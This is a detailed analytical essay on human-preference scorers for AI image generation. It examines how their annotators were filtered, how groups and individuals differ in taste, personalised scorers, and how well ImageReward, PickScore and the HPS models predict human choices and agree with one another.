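Most of the paid annotators had to show that their judgments agreed with someone else's before they could start. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues compared applicants' judgments with those of the researchers and other annotators, and rejected people with low agreement. They took the test set's 466 prompts from annotators who agreed more closely with the researchers. ImageReward's published accuracy on that set therefore measures how well it predicts the preferences of people who judge somewhat like its developers.

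Wu and colleagues were more lenient. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images, and the checkers compared each candidate's first choices with their own. A candidate who often disagreed could still get the job by explaining the decisions well, and 61% of candidates did. This seems a better way to separate unusual taste from carelessness, though it depends on the checkers finding the explanation reasonable. A test that counts matching answers, like the one for HPSv3, rejects careful annotators with different taste along with careless ones.

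Ma and colleagues also filtered the pairs. Their paper gives a threshold of 90% agreement for a pair to enter the dataset and 95% confidence for it to be used in training. The confidence figure can't be a simple share of votes, because one of the paper's examples has a confidence of 0.98 although only eight of nine annotators agreed. If it were a simple share, the 95% threshold would require unanimity, since no pair had more than 19 annotators and one dissenter among 19 lowers agreement to 94.7%. The calculation may give more weight to annotators with better records, since the paper lists "capability" scores for some of them. The paper also reports an average agreement of 76.5% for the whole dataset, which is hard to reconcile with a 90% minimum.

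A strict filter of this kind removes the cases where groups differ, whatever its exact formula. Suppose ten people, seven under 35 and three over 50, judge three pairs of images.

| First image / second image | Younger people choosing the first | Older people choosing the first | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hand / hand with six fingers | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Vivid sunset / muted sunset | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 60% |
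| Two nearly identical sunsets | 4 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 60% |

A 90% agreement threshold keeps only the hands pair, so the training data won't show that all three older people preferred the muted sunset. The threshold would also remove any other pair on which the older people all disagreed with the majority, because three dissenting votes out of ten leave agreement at 70% or less. A researcher who searched the remaining pairs for age differences would find almost none, and might conclude that age doesn't matter.

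The scorer must still score both sunsets, so it has to extrapolate from pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and those pairs don't guarantee a sensible score. Keeping the sunset pair with only its majority label would not help the older people either, because the scorer would learn that vivid is better. If all ten votes were kept, it would at least learn that the choice is close.

Developers filter out pairs like the third anyway because people choose almost at random between images that are nearly equally good, so a scorer gains little from learning those choices. Maerten and colleagues built a scorer that predicts individual users' ratings. Its accuracy on pairs of images rose from about 66% to nearly 80% as they excluded pairs that a user had rated almost the same.

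People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a representative of a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments rated some images twice. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Contested labels are noisier, and filtering them out probably improves a scorer's accuracy on clear cases. But the vivid sunset and the near-identical sunsets both have 60% agreement, so the vote count alone doesn't show whether people differed in taste or chose at random. To find out, a researcher has to know who cast each vote or ask the same people again. Wu and colleagues concede that in most cases they find it hard to tell whether diverging choices in their data reflect noise or different aesthetic criteria.

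### Differences between groups and between individuals

If disagreement were only noise, knowing who is judging would not help predict the judgment. Maerten and colleagues collected data that can be used to test this. About 200 people rated 5,077 images from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, with 15 ratings per image. The annotation platform also supplied each person's age, gender and nationality. The team trained a scorer, PAMELA, that takes these details and a learned description of each user's taste as input.

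They then tested PAMELA on pairs where users had opposite preferences. It predicted a user's choice correctly 61.4% of the time for users whose other ratings it had seen in training and 55.2% for new users, compared with 50% for chance by their account. This suggests that some of the disagreement reflects stable differences in taste. The evidence would be stronger if they had also reported an ordinary scorer's accuracy on these pairs, because a scorer that always predicts the majority's choice could beat 50% if users split unevenly on most pairs.

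PAMELA scored 61.4% for familiar users and 55.2% for new ones, so its advantage over chance was about twice as large for familiar users. It had learned from many more of their ratings, while for each new user it had a demographic profile and 15 ratings. Age, gender and nationality therefore seem to leave much of a person's taste unexplained.

People in a fairly uniform group also disagree about images. The 129 raters in *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of aesthetic judgments, were almost all Japanese or Chinese, and 84.5% had a university degree. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.24 for art, 0.23 for landscapes and 0.19 for fashion. This means that only roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation in ratings came from differences between the images. The rest came from the raters, and it includes lasting differences in taste, noise, and some people's habit of giving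 higher marks to everything. This habit wouldn't affect a choice between two images, so the figures overstate how much people would disagree about pairs.

Groups do differ, however. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), people in several countries rated how well generated images matched their prompts. The average rating was 0.07 lower among people aged 45 and over than among those aged 18 to 24, whereas randomly formed groups differed by only 0.01. Ratings also differed by gender in some countries. Because these ratings measure how well images match prompts, they are only indirect evidence about what people find attractive.

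In a smaller study, *Back to the Communities* (2025), only the youngest South Korean participant called several images demeaning, partly because of how they depicted double eyelids. One participant can't establish an age effect, but a majority vote would erase this participant's objection.

Annotators' age may also help explain why scorers often reward strong colour. When Maerten and colleagues used PAMELA to steer images toward the taste of different age groups, the images for younger users came out more saturated. They argue that ordinary scorers present the taste of their dominant annotators as a universal standard. The annotators for HPS v2 and HPSv3 were mostly under 40, which fits this argument. But the images show only what a model predicted younger people would like, and the team did not test whether the age of those annotators caused the scorers to rate strong colour more highly.

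The largest gap between a scorer and a particular group appears in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*. The researchers worked with a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, a Kenyan organisation for people of short stature, and a US organisation for little people. A representative of each rated up to 300 generated images from 1 to 5 for how well they showed the community as it wished to be seen. For the organisation for people with vision impairments, this included showing blind students in education and careers and depicting a braille display correctly.

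HPS v2's scores hardly tracked these ratings. On new images, the rank correlation was 0.14 for the first organisation, 0.02 for the second and 0.17 for the third. A vision-language model trained on each representative's ratings reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50.

HPS v2's annotators never answered this question, so the scorer's failure shows that general appeal is a poor substitute for good representation, but not that disabled people have different aesthetic taste. Each organisation also had only one rater. The representatives had consulted their members beforehand, but we can't tell from the numbers whether a rating reflects the community's view or the representative's own.

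None of these figures shows exactly how much of the variation comes from differences between groups and how much from differences between individuals. To estimate both, researchers need many ratings per image and a profile of each rater. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (2025) describes two such datasets. In PARA, 438 people rated 31,220 photographs, and in LAPIS, 578 people rated 11,723 artworks, with about 25 ratings per image in each. Both record age, gender and education. PARA also records personality traits and experience with art and photography, while LAPIS records interest in art and knowledge of it. Neither contains generated images, and the datasets used to train the most common preference scorers have no comparable profiles.

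### Personalised scorers

If much of the variation in preferences is between individuals, a scorer should predict choices better when given information about the person choosing. So far the measured gain is modest. For users not in its training data, PAMELA correctly predicted 66.3% of individual preferences between two images after receiving 15 ratings from each user, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, 59.8% for ImageReward and 51.1% for the LAION predictor.

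PAMELA had the advantage of training on images from the same dataset. This probably doesn't explain its whole lead over HPSv3, because the two scored almost the same (68.0% and 67.7%) at predicting average ratings when PAMELA received no information about the user.

To check whether people noticed the difference, Maerten and colleagues also used PAMELA to refine 18 prompts for each of six users, then asked the users to compare the resulting images without knowing how they had been made. Images tailored to the person judging scored 27 Elo points higher than images tailored to someone else, which corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons.

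A simpler approach leaves the existing scorers unchanged and learns how much weight each user gives them. The personal score is a weighted sum, like VisionReward's, but it combines the outputs of several scorers, and its weights are fitted to a few of the user's past choices. One user might give a high weight to an aesthetic score and another to fit with the prompt. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) reports that such weights capture a user's preferences better than the best single score does. The paper tests this on invented users and on real ones from Pick-a-Pic. The test with invented users is easy because their choices were computed from a weighted sum. Real people may care about things that none of the scorers measures, which changing the weights cannot capture.

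*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tries to overcome this limit with a model that reasons in words. The model infers which criteria matter to a user from a few of their past choices, then judges new images by those criteria, without further training for that user.

All of these personalisation methods need a known user with a history of choices. A developer who filters training data has to choose one set of images for everyone who will use the generator, so the developer still has to decide whose preferences to average.

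## How well do the scorers predict what people choose?

Developers usually test a scorer by its pairwise accuracy, the share of image pairs in which it gives the higher score to the image that people chose. Random guessing gives 50% when there are no ties. The upper limit depends on how often people agree, so an accuracy figure means little without the rate of human agreement on the same images.

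The table shows four scorers, each on the test set its own developers collected. The last column gives the LAION aesthetic predictor's accuracy on the same pairs.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Human figure | LAION predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% | 68.0% (outside judges guessing the user's choice) | 56.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 65.3% (one annotator against another) | 57.4% |
| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 78.1% (one annotator against another), 85.0% (one against the average) | 76.8% |
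| HPSv3 | 76.9% | – | 59.9% |

PickScore's test set has 500 pairs, each from a different prompt by a different user. A model gets one point for matching the user's label, half a point if either the model or the user (but not both) chose a tie, and nothing otherwise. Kirstain and colleagues used separate data to set how close two scores must be for each model to predict a tie. A model with no useful information does best by always predicting one. It would score 56.8% if about 14% of the users' labels were ties, and 56.8% is the figure they give for random guessing. The LAION predictor also scored 56.8%.

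ImageReward correctly predicted annotators' choices in 65.1% of 6,399 test comparisons, which covered 466 prompts. That is about as often as two annotators agree with each other. The researchers agreed with one another more often, 71.2% of the time.

For HPS v2, Wu and colleagues had ten people rank each of 400 groups of nine or ten images, which gives 15,300 distinct pairs. The scorer's 83.3% accuracy lies between the two human figures, so whether it does better than people depends on which figure is the right comparison. The accuracies they list for each pair of generators are consistent with a test that uses one label per pair, taken from the averaged ranking, rather than ten separate votes. If so, the right comparison is the human figure of 85.0%, which is slightly above HPS v2's. Wu and colleagues also chose the training settings by accuracy on this same test set. This inflates the result,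 though probably by well under a percentage point, since most of the settings they tried gave nearly the same accuracy.

HPSv3 scored 76.9% on its own test pairs, 66.8% on ImageReward's test set, 72.8% on PickScore's and 85.4% on HPS v2's. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) later reported lower figures for the scorer, 74.0% on HPSv3's test set and 67.3% on PickScore's. The results table in *HPSv3* compares scorers only with each other. If HPSv3's test pairs met the 90% agreement threshold that Ma and colleagues describe, a single annotator would match the majority at least 90% of the time, and 76.9% would be far below human level.

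HPS v2's test set is easier than PickScore's, so the table doesn't show that HPS v2 is the better scorer. The LAION predictor, which scores images without using the prompts, gets 76.8% on HPS v2's pairs but does no better than chance on PickScore's. HPS v2's test set mixes strong generators with much weaker ones, so in many pairs one image plainly looks worse. The images in PickScore's pairs come from a handful of similar generators, often from the same one, and are harder to tell apart.

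### The claim of superhuman prediction

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman" because it predicted people's choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for their human judges. But a scorer can beat human judges just by picking the image most people prefer. Suppose that for every pair in a test, 80% of people prefer image A and 20% prefer image B. A scorer that always picks A correctly predicts a randomly chosen person's choice 80% of the time. A random person who predicts another's choice by naming their own favourite is right only 68% of the time, because both prefer A in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both prefer B in 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

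The scorer beats people by 12 points because it has learned the popular choice, while each person's choice partly reflects individual taste. It has no special insight into images. The advantage exists whenever people disagree. If people split 60–40 between two images, the popular choice matches another person's choice 60% of the time, and a random person's choice matches it 52% of the time. With a 95–5 split, the figures are 95% and 90.5%.

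The human figures for HPS v2 follow the same pattern. If the average annotator agrees with the group's ranking 85% of the time, and all pairs are equally clear-cut, two annotators should agree on 74.5% of pairs. The actual figure is 78.1% because some pairs are clearer than others. Wu and colleagues explain their result by pointing out that a model trained on many annotators can learn the average preference and so exceed one person's accuracy, and they do not claim to have beaten people.

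PickScore's human judges, again friends and colleagues of the research team, were also at a disadvantage because they saw only the prompt and didn't know what the user had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge this and define superhuman performance as beating an annotator in that position. PickScore had no access to the user's idea either, but it was trained on more than half a million choices made in the same app. Some of those choices may have come from the test users, because the team kept test prompts out of the training set but not the people who wrote them.

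The scoring rule may also have helped PickScore. If 14% of labels are ties, a guesser scores best by picking an image only when at least about 58% sure that it beats the other, and calling a tie otherwise. PickScore's threshold for calling ties was tuned to the scoring rule, while the judges used their own sense of when two images were equally good.

PickScore's lead of 2.5 points is small. On 500 examples it amounts to 12 or 13 pairs, and the chance error in an accuracy near 70% is about 4 points in either direction. The paper's margin of 0.142 reflects only the variation between three training runs. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that PickScore predicts a user's choice about as well as an outsider who reads the prompt. A stronger test would compare PickScore with the majority vote of several outsiders, or with the same users judging their own pairs again a week later.

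### Ranking generators instead of images

A lab comparing two generators needs a scorer to rank them correctly overall, even if it misjudges some pairs of images. To test how well scorers do this, Kirstain and colleagues took 14,000 real user choices among images from 45 settings (four generators, each at various guidance scales) and calculated an Elo rating for each setting. They then replaced the users' choices with each scorer's predictions and recalculated the ratings. Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches, they repeated this 50 times with the matches shuffled. The average correlation with the ratings based on users' choices was 0.790 for PickScore, 0.670 for the first HPS, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP.

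PickScore did even better, at 0.917, in the smaller study, which used nine settings and MS-COCO captions. The other test deserves more weight because it has 45 settings and its judgments come from the people who wrote the prompts. But PickScore has an advantage in that test because, unlike its rivals, it was trained on choices from the same app.

ImageReward ranked six generators in the same order as the researchers did, a rank correlation of 1.00, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A scorer that ranked at random would match that order once in 720 tries, so the result is probably not luck, but a merely decent scorer could easily achieve it. The researchers also compared only the best of ten images from each generator, whereas ImageReward's scores were averaged over all ten. The top two generators had average scores of 0.261 and 0.246, so a slightly different set of prompts might have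 reversed them. When Xu and colleagues scored the same generators on MS-COCO captions, DALL-E 2 moved from third place to first. The correlation with the human ranking, which still came from the original prompts, fell to 0.77.

A scorer can often fail to pick the image people preferred from a pair and still rank generators fairly well. On HPSv3's test pairs, the LAION predictor is right 59.9% of the time and ImageReward 58.6%. But Ma and colleagues found that these two scorers' rankings of generators on the HPSv3 benchmark had rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.77 with human rankings, compared with 0.81 for PickScore, 0.87 for HPS v2 and 0.94 for HPSv3.

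Averaging scores over many images shrinks the scorer's random errors. Suppose generator A's images should score 0.2 points higher than generator B's, and the scorer's error on each image is random with a typical size of 1 point. On a single pair, the scorer rates A's image higher only 56% of the time. If a lab averages the scores of 1,000 images from each generator, the typical error in the difference falls to about 0.045 points, and A comes out ahead practically every time.

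Averaging does not remove an error that all of a generator's images share. Suppose the scorer also adds 0.3 points to any strongly saturated image, and all of B's images are saturated. B now leads by 0.1 points on average. On a single pair, the scorer still picks A 47% of the time, but over 1,000 images it ranks B first about 99% of the time, so collecting more images makes the lab more confident in the wrong answer. The high correlations above therefore show that such biases were small compared with the differences between the generators tested. When generators are close in quality, the same biases can determine the ranking. Ma and colleagues found that HPS v2 gave identical scores to three strong recent generators, and that PickScore ranked weak generators well but had trouble with mid-ranked ones.

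### Newer generators and harder prompts

Most scorers were trained on images that now look dated, and they are less accurate on newer ones. The best-known test of this is *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 image pairs from generators such as Imagen 4, GPT-image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, made with demanding prompts from five existing benchmarks. Three professional annotators judged each pair. The table compares the results with those on two earlier test sets.

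| Scorer or judge | HPS v2 test set (2023) | HPSv3 test set (2025) | Multimodal RewardBench 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 74.4% |

With 1,000 pairs, each percentage could be off by about 3 points either way by chance. So HPS v2 and ImageReward are only slightly better than a coin toss on this benchmark, and the gap between PickScore and HPSv3 is too small to show reliably which is better. Kao and colleagues ran the same scorers separately and got similar figures, including 57.4% for PickScore and 59.4% for HPSv3.

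Hu and colleagues suggest that the older scorers do badly because they were trained on images from generators of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era. That is probably part of the reason, but the benchmark's design also lowers their accuracy. Before people saw the pairs, nine AI judges compared each one in both orders, and the team discarded every pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This removed the easy cases, which most scorers would have got right. After annotation, the team also discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear favourite, keeping about half. Agreement among annotators on the remaining pairs was 95.3%. Because the first filter lowers scorer accuracy and the second raises human agreement, the gap between the two is larger than it would be on ordinary pairs.

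In 57% of the pairs, both images come from the same generator, which makes them harder to judge. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70.4% of these pairs and 79.7% of pairs from different generators. Best-of-n selection compares only images from the same generator.

In the results by Kao and colleagues, HPSv3 and PickScore both did better on prompts written to require reasoning than on more general ones. HPSv3 scored 68.0% on the reasoning prompts, which came from R2I-Bench, and 54.0% on the general prompts, which came from EvalMuse. PickScore scored 67.2% and 57.2%. These subsets are small, but they give no sign that the scorers fail mainly on prompts that require reasoning.

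The two earlier test sets can be used to roughly separate ageing from difficulty. HPSv3 trained on both kinds of data, yet its accuracy still drops by 8.5 points from the HPS v2 test set to its own test set, so the newer pairs seem to be harder for any scorer. PickScore drops by 14.2 points and HPS v2 by 18. Part of their extra loss is probably due to ageing, and part may be because only HPSv3 trained on judgments by the same annotators who labelled the newer pairs.

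### Vision-language models as judges

Hu and colleagues simply gave two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, written criteria and asked them to compare the images. Both beat every trained preference scorer on the benchmark by more than ten points. GPT-5's figure may be too low, because GPT-5 was one of the nine judges that decided which pairs were too easy, and Gemini 3 Pro was not. Accuracy also depends heavily on a model's size and generation. GPT-4o, a common judge in earlier benchmarks, reached only 60.3%, level with HPSv3.

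These judges also had the advantage of seeing both images at once, whereas PickScore and HPSv3 score each image separately. Kao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 3 Pro, was right on 70.8% of pairs when it compared the two images directly. When it had to score each image separately, it often gave both the same score, and its accuracy fell to 62.1% with half credit for ties, less than three points above HPSv3.

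Their own method recovers the loss by learning a better set of yes-or-no criteria, with a weight for each, from a few hundred human choices. An image's score is the weighted sum of the judge's answers. With these criteria, Gemini 3 Flash reached 71.4% while scoring images one at a time. So a vision-language model can replace a preference scorer even where a pipeline needs one number per image, though it costs much more per image than a CLIP-sized model.

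Specialised scorers can beat general-purpose judges on data that resembles their training sets. On HPSv3's test set, HPSv3 was right on 74.0% of pairs and Gemini 3 Flash, using direct comparison, on 65.6%. Training fits a specialised scorer to the preferences of a particular group of annotators, which a general judge can't infer from the images and a list of criteria.

Hu and colleagues tested whether benchmark accuracy matters in use by having seven vision-language judges select the best of eight candidate images. Judges that were more accurate on the benchmark also made better selections, with correlations above 0.8. When GPT-5 made the selections, the generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on a separate test, GenAI-Bench. GenAI-Bench is scored automatically, so the result shows that automatic measures agree but doesn't directly show that people liked the selected images more.

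### Richly detailed images

One proposed cause of ageing is that better generators add details that aren't in the prompt. In 2025, Ba, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give such images lower scores. They used a language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones, generated an image from each version with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and scored both images against the short prompt. The detailed images had lower average scores on CLIP, ImageReward, HPS v2 and PickScore, but a higher average on the LAION predictor, which doesn't use the prompt (6.78 compared with 6.56).

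To explain this, they divide the information in an image, I(v), into the part it shares with the text, I(v;t), and everything else, I(v|t). They then approximate the CLIP score as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v)), with I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t).

Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain image shows 9 of them and adds 9 units of its own, so I(v) is 18 and the score is 9/√180, or 0.67. A rich image shows all 10 and adds 30, so I(v) is 40 and the score is 10/√400, or 0.50. The rich image fits the prompt better but scores lower because its extra detail increases the denominator. Each improvement raised the score while generators were still missing parts of the prompt, but once they depict nearly everything in it, further richness can only lower the score.

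The formula is a helpful analogy, but CLIP calculates the angle between two vectors and does not measure information. Training on human choices could also teach a scorer to reward detail, and the data suggest that this largely offsets any penalty. PickScore's average fell only from 22.034 to 22.012, a difference so small that it predicts an even split between the two images. ImageReward's fell from 0.955 to 0.914, which also predicts a nearly even split. These scorers gave the added detail almost no credit, which is a weaker fault than penalising it.

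In another test, Ba and colleagues compared detailed images, which state-of-the-art generators made from expanded prompts, with the images that users had preferred in the Pick-a-Pic data. PickScore gave the detailed image the higher score in 75.4% of cases, HPS v2 in 71.6%, ImageReward in 58.0% and plain CLIP in 52.8%. The detailed images also came from stronger generators, which may explain why PickScore and HPS v2 favored them.

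The larger problem is that nobody voted on these pairs. Ba and colleagues ranked the detailed image first because they assumed people would like it better, but a user who types "a red bicycle" may not want a cobbled street and a sunset as well. The new scorer they trained on this ranking picks the detailed image 100% of the time, which suggests that it has learned to recognise how the image was made. On the pairs with human labels, its accuracy is 66.4%, compared with 74.8% for PickScore, which was trained on similar data.

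### How large a score gap has to be

For a scorer trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the gap between two images' scores corresponds to a predicted share of people who will choose the higher-scoring image. A predicted share of p corresponds to a gap of log(p/(1 − p)), so 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.41 points and 90% to a gap of 2.20.

The preference probabilities a scorer predicts can be overconfident. A scorer trained on majority labels, or only on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, learns how likely the majority is to favour an image, which can be close to certain even when 30% of people disagree. On the HPSv3 benchmark, the generator Kolors averages 10.55 and Stable Diffusion 3 averages 5.31. Taken literally, and ignoring HPSv3's uncertainty estimates, that gap implies that 99.5% of people would choose a typical Kolors image over a typical Stable Diffusion 3 image, which is hard to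 believe.

Data from Wu and colleagues let us compare HPS v2 scores with people's actual choices. In the table below, each gap is the difference between two generators' average HPS v2 scores across four prompt styles. The other columns come from the human-ranked test set.

| Generators compared | Gap in average score | Two annotators agree | HPS v2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.0 | 66.0% | 78.5% |
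| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4 | 0.2 | 65.2% | 72.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and CogView2 | 0.7 | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and FuseDream | 1.9 | 83.6% | 92.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 3.6 | 93.1% | 98.8% |
| VQGAN+CLIP and VQ-Diffusion | 1.3 | 65.3% | 51.5% |

In the first five rows, annotators agree about 65% of the time when the gap is below 1 point, and more than 80% of the time when it is about 2 points or more. A gap of 0.2 between two generators can be statistically reliable because it is an average over 3,200 prompts, but a user would barely notice it, since the better generator would win perhaps 55% of the time.

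The reverse also happens in the first row, where DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 have the same average score but HPS v2 predicts the better image in 78.5% of their pairs, because each generator does well on different prompts. The gap between two generators' average scores is therefore a poor guide to any particular pair of their images.

The last row shows why a fixed threshold is unreliable. HPS v2 scores VQGAN+CLIP 1.3 points above VQ-Diffusion, so by the formula VQGAN+CLIP should win about 78% of comparisons, if the scale matches the one used in training. On the actual pairs, the scorer did no better than chance, although annotators agreed with one another as often as they did about the two versions of Stable Diffusion. VQGAN+CLIP adjusts an image until CLIP rates it a good match for the prompt, which may inflate its score from a scorer built on CLIP. This can't be the whole explanation,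 because FuseDream also optimises against CLIP and gets a much lower average.

A lab that wants a dependable threshold has to measure it on its own generators. It can collect a few hundred human choices, group the pairs by score gap, and find the gap at which people choose the higher-scoring image as often as the lab requires. It would have to repeat this whenever the generator changes. Kirstain and colleagues similarly used separate validation data to set the threshold below which PickScore declares a tie.

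## Do the scorers agree with one another?

Developers test their scorers on one another's data, which gives indirect evidence of whether the scorers agree. The table shows how six preference scorers performed on four test sets, with each scorer's result on its own developers' set in bold. Most of these figures appear in the HPSv3 paper by Ma and colleagues.

| Scorer | ImageReward's set | Pick-a-Pic | HPS v2's set | HPSv3's set |
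|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | **65.1%** | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| HPS | 61.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 63.8% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | **70.5%** | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | **83.3%** | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | **76.9%** |
| MPS | 67.5% | 63.1% | 83.5% | 64.3% |

Some sets are easier than others, so scores should only be compared within a column. Among the scorers from 2023, PickScore leads on Pick-a-Pic and HPS v2 leads on its own set. Ba and colleagues found an even larger lead for PickScore on the second version of the Pick-a-Pic data, where it reached 74.8%, compared with 67.0% for HPS v2 and 64.6% for ImageReward. HPSv3 does well on every set, but its training data included pairs from all four collections, so none of these results test it on an unfamiliar collection.

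Small differences between scorers' results mean little, because papers report different figures for the same scorer on the same test set. Wu and colleagues measured PickScore at 62.9% on ImageReward's test set, while Ma and colleagues report 61.6%.

A home advantage could come from the annotators, the prompts or the images. The first HPS offers a clue about the annotators. It beats HPS v2 on Pick-a-Pic by almost three points, although HPS v2 has a larger backbone and learned from about 25 times as many choices. HPS learned from Discord users choosing among images for their own prompts, much as Pick-a-Pic's users did, whereas HPS v2 learned from contractors with instructions to put looks first. (The two figures come from different papers, which may have counted ties differently.)

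Kirstain and colleagues suggested several reasons why PickScore outperformed other scorers on their data, including its backbone and the size and source of its dataset, but left it to others to separate these factors' effects. Ma and colleagues later did part of this by training the HPSv3 network on each older dataset in turn.

| Training data | ImageReward's set | Pick-a-Pic | HPS v2's set | HPSv3's set |
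|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | **65.5%** | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | **70.6%** | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| HPS v2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | **82.3%** | 66.6% |

When scorers share the same backbone, the one trained on each dataset does best on that dataset's own test set, so differences in data alone can create a home advantage. The advantage is largest on Pick-a-Pic, at 6.2 points, where the two images are often similar and the choice depends more on taste. It is smallest on HPS v2's test set, at 1.8 points, probably because many of those pairs are so unequal that almost any group of annotators would choose the same image. The experiment can't show whether annotators, prompts or images matter most, because all three differ between datasets.

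Each figure in the Pick-a-Pic row is also within 0.7 points of PickScore's in the first table, although PickScore is a CLIP model much smaller than the seven-billion-parameter vision-language model used here. For this dataset at least, the backbone made little difference to how well the scorer did on each test.

### Comparing scores for the same images

Accuracy doesn't show whether two scorers make the same choices. If one is right on 70% of pairs and the other on 67%, they could agree on as few as 37% of the pairs or as many as 97%, depending on how much their errors overlap. Papers usually report each scorer's accuracy or average score, not how often two scorers pick the same image.

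The best-of-100 experiment by Kirstain and colleagues partly measures agreement between scorers. The LAION predictor scored PickScore's selected image above CLIP's for 68.5% of prompts, and CLIP scored PickScore's image above the LAION predictor's for 90.5%. PickScore's selections therefore did fairly well on both looks and fit with the prompt, though CLIP and the LAION predictor often selected different images.

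More papers publish average scores for a list of generators, which readers can use to calculate how similarly two scorers rank them. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied nine scorers to twelve inpainting systems, which fill in a masked part of an existing image. The team had trained two of the systems on the scorers' own ratings, so it is fairer to leave those out. For the other ten, the average scores on the BrushBench benchmark give a rank correlation between 0.92 (PickScore and HPS v2) and 0.99 for any two of PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2, HPSv3 and the LAION predictor. CLIPScore's ranking is much less similar, with a correlation of 0.45 with PickScore and 0.60 with HPS v2.

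These high correlations partly reflect how much the systems differ in quality. PickScore and HPS v2 put the same two systems last by a wide margin, and without those two their correlation falls to 0.83. They also have the same top three, but in a different order:

- PickScore ranks FLUX.1 Fill first, HD-Painter second and BrushNet third.
- HPS v2 ranks HD-Painter first, BrushNet second and FLUX.1 Fill third.

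These scorers differ on the part of the ranking that a lab needs when choosing between strong systems. Their disagreement over BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill is mild, however. HPS v2 puts BrushNet ahead by only 0.03 points, and on a second benchmark, EditBench, both scorers give FLUX.1 Fill clearly higher scores.

ImageReward and CLIPScore disagreed more sharply when Xu and colleagues tested six generators. CLIPScore ranked Stable Diffusion 1.4 first, while ImageReward ranked it fourth. The correlation between the two scorers' full rankings was 0.60.

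### Why agreement is weak confirmation

Suppose two scorers are right on 70% and 67% of pairs, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 46.9% of pairs (0.70 × 0.67) and both are wrong on 9.9% (0.30 × 0.33), so they agree on about 57%. If they agree much more often, either they share errors or the test mixes easy pairs, which both get right, with hard ones.

Differences in difficulty between pairs can't by themselves raise two scorers' agreement above the weaker scorer's accuracy, as long as neither scorer does worse than chance on any kind of pair. Suppose both scorers are always right on 34 pairs out of 100, and the weaker one is right on only half of the other 66. The weaker scorer is then right on 34 + 33 = 67 pairs. If its verdicts on the 66 harder pairs are unrelated to the other scorer's, the two agree on half of those, so they also agree on 67 pairs in total. If they agreed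 on 85% of pairs, they would have to be getting many of the same pairs wrong.

Even then, the problem could be the labels. When a label records a single vote from someone in the minority, two scorers that correctly predicted the majority's choice both count as wrong.

To rule this out, a researcher needs many votes per pair and can start with pairs on which at least nine people in ten agree. Suppose each scorer is wrong on 15% of those pairs. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 2% (0.15 × 0.15). If both guess at random on the same 30% and are right on the rest, both will be wrong on 7.5%. A figure of 10% would suggest a shared error, and the researcher could check those pairs for a cause, such as strong colours in the rejected images. HPS v2's test set would suit this analysis because ten people ranked every group of images.

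### Shared ancestry

The scorers are likely to share some errors. PickScore and HPS v2 both start from CLIP-H, and their developers used nearly the same training recipe. Both also shrink images so much that small defects can disappear, so their agreement on an image is not evidence that it lacks such defects. ImageReward has a different backbone, but its prompts come from DiffusionDB, as do most of those for HPS v2. Stable Diffusion also generated many of the images in the ImageReward and HPS v2 datasets.

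The scorers' origins only partly overlap, and differences in training data can lead them to favour different images. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate brightness, composition and colour in 1,000 image pairs each from HPS v2's training data and PickScore's, which is called Pick-a-Pic. In HPS v2's data, the preferred images scored higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and -0.2. They argue that this is why HPS v2 favours bright, intricate and vivid images, while PickScore favours dim, simple and muted ones.

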